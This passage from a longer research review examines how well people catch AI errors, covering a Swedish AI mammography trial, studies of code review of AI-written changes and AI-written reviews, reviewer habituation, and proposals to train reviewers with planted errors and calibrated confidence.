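The strongest evidence in favour of AI in radiology comes from a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

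| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers with no more false alarms, and Sánchez adds that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. If radiologists had relied on the AI so much that they missed many more cancers overall, interval cancers should have increased. The trial is therefore good evidence against large net harm in this programme.

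It does not follow that the radiologists caught the AI's errors on hard cases. The trial compared two complete ways of screening, and the sensitivity of the one with AI depends on three quantities:

overall sensitivity = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *u*

Radiologists' overall sensitivity when they read with AI depends on the share of cancers the AI marks, the share of marked cancers they recall, and the share of unmarked cancers they recall. Only the last of these measures how often they catch cancers the AI missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI marks 85% of cancers. Radiologists who recall 92% of the marked cancers and 15% of the unmarked ones have an overall sensitivity of about 80.5%. Radiologists who recall 88% of the marked cancers and 38% of the unmarked ones have about the same overall sensitivity, but they catch more than twice as many of the AI's misses.

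An AI system that is good at finding ordinary cancers can therefore raise the total number of cancers found even if radiologists become worse at finding the ones it misses. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in medical imaging, describes a similar pathology example in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. In the Swedish trial, a cancer with a low AI score also had one radiologist looking for it instead of two. All the women came from the ordinary screening population, so the trial did not test how radiologists who are used to the AI perform on a harder set of cases.

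Sánchez also cautions that most trials are large enough to detect benefits but few are designed to detect harm. The evidence of harm comes mainly from small experiments with unusually many AI errors. It is weaker than the evidence of benefit, perhaps partly because of the questions researchers have chosen to study.

Those experiments had to include so many errors because a radiologist in ordinary screening sees very few. The AI half of the Swedish trial had about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. In the Norwegian sample, the AI gave about one cancer in five less than its maximum score. If the same were true in Sweden, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 8 such cancers. The radiologist would find out quickly about the ones that led to a recall and a biopsy. The others, the misses that could teach the radiologist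 most, might take up to two years to come to light.

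## Evidence from code review

Programmers who work on the same software usually check each other's code before it goes into use. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and describes their purpose. Automated tests run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewer reads the change, comments on any problems, and either approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared program. AI systems now write many of these changes and also review some. How well people check AI-written code is a separate question from how well they check code when they can also see an AI-written review of it.

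*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) found that reviewers form a mental model of the change and compare it with the solution they expected. This comparison can expose a kind of bug the reviewer has never seen. But it works only if the reviewer has some idea of what the right solution looks like, which is less likely on a harder change.

### One function with three bugs

Suppose an online shop asks an AI system for a function that sets the delivery fee. The request says that delivery costs 5 pounds and is free for orders of 50 pounds or more. The AI system writes:

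```
def delivery_fee(order_total)
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The first line should end with a colon. Python can't run the function without it, and most editors underline the syntax error, so a reviewer can find it without knowing anything about the shop.

The second line gives free delivery only on orders above 50 pounds, so a customer who spends exactly 50 has to pay for delivery. Tests with orders of 20 and 80 pounds would pass despite this boundary error. To notice it, the reviewer must compare the code with the request and think of an order of exactly 50 pounds.

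The third bug breaks the shop's rule that gift cards do not count towards the 50 pounds. Neither the request nor the code mentions this rule, so the function looks right to anyone who doesn't know it. If the AI system also wrote the tests, it would have based them on the same request, so they would pass too.

The gift card rule is missing from this function, just as the authority is missing from the lawyer's brief. Testing the boundary values does not reveal the omission, and a change that affects many parts of a business probably depends on more such rules.

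### People reviewing AI-written code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about difficulty. Its 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The experimenters varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI system. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no significant effect, and there was no good evidence that it mattered more for complex code.

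Hit rates can fall as code gets more complex, possibly because reviewers find the bug harder to see or because they accept suggestions more readily. Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to increase mental load and uncertainty, making a ready-made suggestion more attractive. That would partly be a change in response bias. The experiment also compared different people at each level of complexity, so it shows that complex code is harder to review, but not whether experience with simple code helps or harms a reviewer who moves on to complex code.

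Other experiments with labels gave different results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine, in this case an older automated repair tool. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 people found and repaired bugs in code that a language model had written. Those who knew where the code came from did better, and they also tended to search the code more and have a higher mental workload.

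The tasks may explain part of the difference. Tang's participants had to investigate and repair the code, so extra caution had time to help, whereas Singh's participants only had to accept or reject a revision. In any case, reviewers can't infer where bugs are likely to be just from knowing that an AI system wrote the code.

Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and found that the most frequently reported bugs were functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. In a survey they describe of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models to write code, most respondents considered most kinds of bug easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type, and syntax bugs were the easiest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions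 and forgotten edge cases.

Respondents thought these harder bugs resembled the ones that human developers make. The AI errors that gave them the most trouble therefore looked familiar, which is some evidence against the worry about "alien mistakes" that no person would make. But this was a small survey of opinions, and people can't report bugs they never noticed.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code written by people with code written by three language models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and more often contained unused parts and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Because clutter is visible, a reviewer could easily learn to associate it with AI code and mistake a tidy change for a safe one. Newer models may write code differently, and the disputed programming experiment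 by Wen and colleagues suggested that training can remove the bugs reviewers usually look for. Figures pooled over many models and tasks also cannot show how the mix of bugs changes as the work gets harder.

### What changes with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes by AI coding agents in public software projects during 2025. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same.

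Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for this is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers think reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But comments only record the problems reviewers find, so if the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful as before.

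The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the period. They argue that better agents don't fully explain the rise in approval, because approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. Better agents should have raised approval for newcomers and experienced reviewers alike.

Experience could also have improved the changes being reviewed. Someone who assigns work to an agent may learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found, in a separate sample, that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If many of Yu's reviewers were in that position, some of their rising approval may reflect a better sense of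 the agent's errors, which they used to choose tasks rather than to find bugs. Neither study tested this.

A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the language of people's reviews changed as they gained experience. This confirms that their reviewing changed in some way, but it doesn't show that they missed more bugs.

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict habituation. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both could be true, because the trend concerns whether anyone reviews a change, while habituation concerns how closely they review it. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can reverse depending on reasonable choices in the analysis. For example, whether agent-written changes get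 more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as the reviewer or the author.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined for changes with and without signs of AI use. That may mean reviewers are paying less attention, but this rate also falls when people submit longer changes.

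If reviewers are letting more bugs through, more bug fixes should follow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested this at one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which has nothing to do with defects. The difference between the two increases was not significant, so these developers were apparently just busier. The researchers call the result suggestive, since they could not link a fix to the change that had caused the bug. Counting fixes within a week or two would also miss the violated gift card rule if nobody complained for months.

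### People using AI-written reviews

In a "lights-off" software factory, AI systems both write and review the code, with little or no human supervision. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) warns against trusting AI-written reviews too much and cites a controlled experiment with professional developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024).

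In that experiment, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience completed 72 reviews of small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs. For a third of the reviews, the developers worked without help. For another third, they started from a review written by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had prepared these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatically generated, to simulate a perfect tool.

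| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews made the developers' own reviews longer without helping them find more of the planted issues. The differences in time and confidence were not significant. Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it had commented on.

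The formula from the Swedish screening trial gives a rough estimate of how often the developers caught issues that ChatGPT had missed. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers kept 89% to 100% of these and ended up with 50% of all the planted issues, they found only about 14% to 22% of the ones ChatGPT missed. Without help, they found half of all the issues. The estimate mixes averages with medians, and the issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. Still, it resembles the radiology results, where readers caught fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked.

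ChatGPT missed some serious bugs. In one, a program that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8. Two other developers rated how serious the issues were on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the additional ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. This is the basis for the conclusion that AI reviews drew attention to minor issues and did not help with serious ones.

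This conclusion calls for some caution. Most of the planted issues were faults such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, which make a program harder to maintain but would not have made it give wrong results. The two raters agreed only modestly, although they seldom disagreed by the full two points. The experiment had 24 reviews in each group, so its estimate is also imprecise. For someone who would find half the issues alone, it is compatible with finding anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of them with ChatGPT's review.

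Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading an AI review. They also note that participants may not have known when to accept the AI's comments because they were unfamiliar with such tools. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an AI review when they have little or no learned sense of the system's errors, not how they react after months of use.

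AI reviews have improved greatly since GPT-4. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, reported 71.9% of the bugs among its five most important comments. Five months earlier, the best model reported 47.7%.

People had noticed half of these bugs during the original review, and the AI reviewer found 79.6% of those. The other half were discovered only after the change was merged, and the AI found 64.2% of them. Bugs that people miss thus also tend to be harder for the AI, as with the cancers that both radiologists and software missed. An AI reviewer that finds most of the bugs people missed could still be very useful, provided that people don't search less thoroughly because of it.

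The AI reviewers did worse on larger and more varied changes, and on bugs they could understand only by looking at distant parts of the program. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because spotting the bugs there more often required knowledge of the project.

AI reviewers have particular trouble finding bugs when the relevant knowledge isn't written down. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs in short functions and asked AI models to review each function five times. Claude found all five textbook boundary errors every time. For bugs that violated field-specific rules the code did not mention, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. In a third experiment, none of the four AI reviewers ever noticed a violated rule about medical diagnosis codes. When a bug swapped the values for aviation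 fuel reserves, Claude mistook the swapped values for the official ones and declared the code correct.

Zietsman designed these small sets of bugs to test the idea, and no human reviewers took part. The results show only that AI reviewers can be excellent at finding one kind of bug and miss another entirely. A human reviewer who has seen an AI reliably catch boundary errors may trust its review just as much on a function with a hidden gift card rule.

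Developers seem to have some sense that AI review suits some changes better than others. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred to have the AI review first, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. These preferences do not show that they used the AI reviews well.

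### How reviewers say they judge AI-written changes

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If they were still unsure about a change at the end of a review, 44% would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19% if it was human-written.

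Their reasons suggest that they had lost a source of information. Reviewers of a colleague's code can draw on the colleague's record and knowledge of that part of the program, and ask what a line is for. With AI-written changes, respondents looked more at the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and at whether the change was small. The share who would pause a review because nobody clearly took responsibility for the change rose from 15% to 29%. In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but wanted a limited scope, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

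Respondents also said that they examined tests more closely for AI-written changes but were less willing to treat the tests as sufficient proof. More of them relied on working through critical cases themselves (55%, compared with 29% for human-written changes), and some would write part of the code again to check it. These precautions are sensible because tests can share the code's mistaken assumptions. But reviewers may not take them when they are busy, given that Yu's reviewers approved more AI-written changes as they gained experience. The survey also put the two versions of each question side by side, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the difference.

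No study of code review seems to have let people learn an AI system's bugs on simple changes and then counted how many they catch in complex ones. Even more basic measurements are scarce. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of how many defects reviewers detect in AI-written changes and whether their approvals and confidence are justified.

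## Training reviewers across levels of difficulty

Radiologists and programmers mostly learn about an AI system's errors on the job, from the ones they happen to notice. An employer could instead show them errors chosen in advance, at several levels of difficulty, and tell them which ones they missed. Such training would combine existing methods, such as teaching people where an AI system fails and giving them feedback on planted errors. There is evidence for each method, but little of it comes from people who trained on easier work and then moved to harder work.

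### How the training would work

The law firm would start with old matters whose right answers it now knows, and run its current AI system on them. It would sort the matters by three measures: how often lawyers get them wrong, how often the AI system gets them wrong over several attempts, and how often reviewers miss a known error in the draft. Splitting the matters into an easier and a harder half on each measure gives eight groups. The firm needs all three measures because a matter can be hard on one and easy on another.

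Next, the firm would make sure every stratum contains enough errors of every kind. If the AI system almost never omits a controlling decision from an easy memo, someone would have to delete one from a sound draft. Researchers call this seeding. The firm would also include enough sound drafts that lawyers could not score well by rejecting everything.

For each draft, the lawyer would estimate the chance that it is right, review it, and accept, correct or reject it. Feedback would follow at once, showing the errors the lawyer missed and any sound passages the lawyer changed. The firm would record the hit rate for each kind of error in each stratum, the share of sound drafts the lawyer rejected, and the calibration:

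calibration gap = average estimated chance that a draft is right − share of drafts that are right

A positive gap means the lawyer trusts the AI system too much. The firm should calculate the gap from unaltered drafts, because planted errors raise the error rate.

Estimating a hit rate near 50% to within 20 percentage points either way takes about 25 errors. With two kinds of error and eight strata, each lawyer would have to review 400 errors, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each, not counting sound drafts. A firm would probably have to merge some strata or pool results from several lawyers, and would then know less about each lawyer.

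When the firm updated its AI system, it would run the new version on the same matters and count the drafts that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, as in the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues. If there were many, the lawyers would need new lessons. When the firm took on a new kind of work, it would add a stratum for it and test the lawyers before giving any feedback, to see how much of their skill had carried over.

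### Lessons on where an AI system fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people judge a new case by similar cases they remember, so someone who has seen an AI system fail on one question will distrust it on similar questions and follow old habits everywhere else. Based on this assumption, their algorithm chooses which examples to teach. At each step, it picks the example and the size of the region around it that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together. If all the cases in a region call for the same response, the algorithm provably achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the largest reduction possible with that number of examples.

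In the experiment, online workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers went through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, learned the correct answer and the AI's answer, and saw two contrasting examples that marked the edge of the region the lesson covered. They then wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. Afterwards they got 15 new questions without feedback, and could answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

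Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right rules, although the AI's errors followed the topics perfectly. These 25 averaged 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their final answers matched the correct ones, and the others averaged 53.5. Some of this gap may be because more able or careful workers were also more likely to find the rules. The whole group averaged 58.2, about the same as 50 untaught workers (57.6), who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Taught workers did better than untaught ones on questions they answered themselves, but worse on questions they left to the AI.

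The lessons left out two of the 11 topics. When workers who had taken the lessons relied on the AI for these two topics, they scored 43, compared with 51 on the topics they had studied. Workers who had not taken the lessons scored about the same on both sets. The lessons may have helped little beyond the topics they covered, but there were so few questions on the other two that the difference could be due to chance.

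Since half the workers had missed the rules, a later version states them in words. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, start from records of how people did on their own and when they followed the AI. Their program searches these records for groups of similar cases where people would do better with a different habit:

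gain = errors under people's present habit − errors if they followed the new rule

Suppose lawyers accept all 50 drafts on state tax law and 30 are wrong, but they would make only 10 errors doing the work themselves. The rule "do these yourself" then has a gain of 20, the number of errors it would prevent. The program keeps a rule if the gain is large enough, the group of cases it covers is neither too small nor too large, and most of those cases call for the same response. A language model then describes the group. To refine the description, the program looks for cases that match it but are outside the group, and for cases in the group that match it poorly.

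Mozannar and colleagues tested lessons based on these rules on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time and people alone 78.5%. People who used the AI without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and people who had taken the lessons 82.6%. Showing people the rules during the task, in addition to the lessons, did not help further (79.9%).

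The lessons made no difference on the second task, which used multiple-choice exam questions (74.4% with them and 75.0% without). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI scored so much higher than people on these questions (72.9% against 52.8%) and because its explanations often revealed when it was unsure. Lessons may also work better where people can partly judge the answer themselves, as with the photographs, but two tasks are too few to tell. In both tasks the test cases came from the same collection as the lessons, so the experiment did not test reviewers on harder tasks.

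These programs could still help a firm choose its strata, because they can find weak spots that people might not think to look for. The AI in the traffic light task was right on 86% of the photographs with no traffic lights and 90% of those with more than five, but only 62% of those with one to four. A firm that sorted cases only by how hard people find them could easily miss this pattern.

### Planted errors

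Airports already measure the hit rates of their security officers, called screeners, on the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and gives the screener feedback. Without it, screeners would get almost no practice at finding bombs and guns, because real ones are so rare in luggage. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

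The planted images do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged 34% to contain a visible fault or an unrealistic scene. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose, but warn that screeners could learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Lawyers could likewise learn to spot planted citations if their formatting differed slightly from that of real ones.

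Planted targets can also help people find real ones, as long as the two are alike. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms hardly changed.

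In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students found more targets of that kind but no more of the other kind. Eye tracking in a third experiment, where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes similar to the more common planted target. They did not inspect more shapes than before. This focus on one kind of target resembles the narrow caution of the Berlin students and suggests that a firm should plant omissions as well as false citations.

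A fourth experiment indicated that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. In the first experiment, the planted targets had raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Planted errors might likewise raise a reviewer's hit rate but worsen calibration, by making the reviewer believe that the AI system makes more errors than it does. Telling reviewers the true error rate would correct that belief but might also remove some of the benefit.

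Writing realistic errors into expert work takes a lot of effort. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of right and wrong solutions, with the errors marked, for testing methods of supervising AI. For one collection, of advanced science questions, a language model drafted the flawed solutions. Specialists, most of whom had doctorates, then revised them, trying to make each error subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the web. They rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 drafts.

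Each flawed solution in that collection has its first wrong step marked, so a trainer could show a reviewer where the reasoning failed. But these are errors that a specialist expects to be convincing, and an AI system may make different ones. The medical collection avoids this problem by using a model's own wrong answers.

### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

A general lesson about AI takes much less time than any of this. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of them read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with pictures of its mistakes. Reading it took them a little over four minutes on average. The other 17 read only a short introduction. All 36 then solved eight mathematical puzzles,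 each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored a correct recommendation | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The drop in the first row was not statistically significant, but the rise in the second was. Overall, students who had read the full text made the wrong choice about ChatGPT's advice 43% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the others. Those who read the full text seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at recognising errors. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

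Urging people to be sceptical had a similar effect in experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a news item from a German research centre. People sorted images with advice from an AI, and the researchers deliberately lowered the quality of the advice as the experiment went on. Urging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

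A specific warning may do more. Puppart and Aru report that Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by telling people in a short text that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data. But even precise information about the error rate can have little effect. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians judged a language model's answers to questions chosen because the model did badly on them. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of the questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement among the other nine stayed at about 54%. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so the comparison is rough.

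Practice seems to help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer from the model, judging the answer, and trying again if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, but half of these questions left out important information.

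Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. When they used a poor suggestion, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. The two groups accepted good suggestions about equally often, so the workshop did not just make pupils more suspicious of everything. The practice exercises had not been about science, so the habit carried over to a new subject.

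The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The skill was noticing that a question or answer was incomplete. Clerc and colleagues did not teach or test checking facts against outside sources, which is closer to what the lawyer does.

Reviewers who know that an AI system makes mistakes may still decide not to check its work. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports interviews with software engineering students about their reliance on AI. Some knew it could give them wrong information and accepted the risk. Students described deadlines that left them little control over how they worked, while some said relaxed deadlines had given them time to do their own research. A firm that trained its lawyers but gave them ten minutes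 to check each appellate brief would probably see little benefit.

### Whether practice carries over to harder cases

Skills gained through practice often fail to transfer. *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task* gives an example from perceptual learning, the improvement of sight or hearing through practice. People look at two vertical lines, one above the other, and learn to tell whether the upper one is slightly to the left or right of the lower one. If the experimenter then turns the display on its side, their performance returns to its starting level.

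Merav Ahissar and Shaul Hochstein argued in 1997 that the difficulty of the practice affects how well such learning transfers. According to the summary of the research in *Perceptual Learning in the Absence of Task or Stimulus Specificity*, people who practise telling apart clearly different things tend to improve on new material too. When the differences are fine and need close attention, the improvement is limited to what they practised. This would be a reason for reviewers to begin with easy cases.

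Later experiments complicate this advice. According to *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, Jeter and colleagues found that learning carried over to new tasks that needed little precision, but not to those that needed a lot. *Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli* similarly reports that people who had practised on fine differences between faces got better at telling apart faces that differed more but were partly hidden by visual noise. The law firm needs training that carries over to harder work, but if reviewing works the same way, training will carry over more readily to easier work.

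Easy practice may also teach less. Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013), in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, trained people to distinguish visual patterns and found that hard training improved their performance more than easy training did. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* describes a similar result for sounds, where people learned less when the sounds were so different that nearly every answer was correct. One proposed compromise is to start with easy cases and gradually increase the difficulty. However, people in the sound experiment also learned well from very difficult tasks, and even from trying to distinguish identical sounds.

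The length and variety of practice also affect transfer. Jeter and colleagues found substantial transfer early in training, but after extensive training the improvement was specific to the practised task. Other experiments produced transfer by training people on several features or in several locations. These results support mixing strata from early on, rather than having the lawyers spend months on short memos before they see a brief.

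All these experiments involved simple judgements about sights and sounds, so they are weak evidence about legal work. A lawyer can use an explanation to understand why a draft is wrong and apply the reason to other drafts, which someone comparing two lines cannot do. A lawyer may also fail on a harder case because they lack knowledge that practice with AI errors will not supply.

### When nobody has a reliable answer

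The main obstacle to this training is that the hardest work often has no reliable answer key. For the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians answered each question independently. They could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician's answer matched the official key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differed, so they marked all 97 as unreliable.

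A trainer would have to leave out such cases too, which would probably remove many of the hardest ones. Legal arguments pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Three lawyers checked AI-written arguments about the law of evidence, and in 58 of the 254 sentences, only one of them found a fault. If a trainer gave feedback on disputed cases, reviewers could learn to reject correct work. Training with full feedback therefore has to stop below the hardest level, though partial substitutes exist.

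The firm can test the lawyer with planted errors without having a full answer key. It can delete a decision it knows is controlling from a difficult brief, without knowing whether the rest of the brief is right, and see whether the lawyer notices. This measures how often the lawyer catches one kind of error in hard material. It does not show whether the lawyer's other objections are sound, or how well the lawyer catches errors that nobody thought to plant.

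When the answer arrives late, as with court rulings and interval cancers, a trainer can save the cases and use them years later, when reviewers can get immediate feedback. By then the firm may use a different AI system, so it would have to run the new one on the old cases. If the new system had learned the outcomes from its training data, it would look better than it was. In law, the outcome is also an imperfect measure of a brief's quality because a faulty brief can win.

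Reviewers could also practise on hard problems whose answers a computer can check. For the programming collection in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues ran each flawed program on existing tests to confirm that it had a bug. Reviewers could train on such programs without seeing the test results. But checking only the final answer can miss wrong reasoning. In the mathematics collection, four of the deliberately corrupted solutions happened to reach the correct answer despite serious calculation errors. Problems with checkable answers may also produce a different mix of errors from open-ended work, where tests may not cover an unwritten requirement like the shop's gift card rule.

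Confidence scores could help a reviewer decide how much to trust an answer that nobody can check directly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

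The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Advice with calibrated labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2 for advice with miscalibrated labels. Participants tended to follow high-confidence advice even when it was wrong and to ignore low-confidence advice even when it was right. They rated advice with calibrated labels only slightly more useful (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4), so they might not notice if a system's confidence labels stopped being reliable.

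This definition applies to single cases, whereas calibration normally describes a system's whole record. When a well-calibrated system is 90% confident, it is still wrong one time in ten, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment therefore compares helpful labels with misleading ones, and a well-calibrated system would produce both. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

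The firm would also have to know whether the scores are reliable on its hardest briefs, and it can't measure that without knowing which of those briefs are right. Scores calibrated on memos may not be calibrated on briefs. In SciPredict, the models' confidence did not consistently predict their accuracy.

Reviewers also can't tell from a low score whether they would do any better themselves. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated both the AI's and the person's chance of being right on each case. They inferred each person's decision rules from a few answers, let the person correct the rules, and calculated how well those rules worked on similar cases. In an experiment with 293 people, participants trusted the AI more appropriately when both estimates were used than when they were shown only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. The task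 was to predict people's incomes from census-style data, which included thousands of known answers. The firm would have few similar cases with known answers for an unsettled point of law, so its estimate of the lawyer's chance of being right would be rougher.
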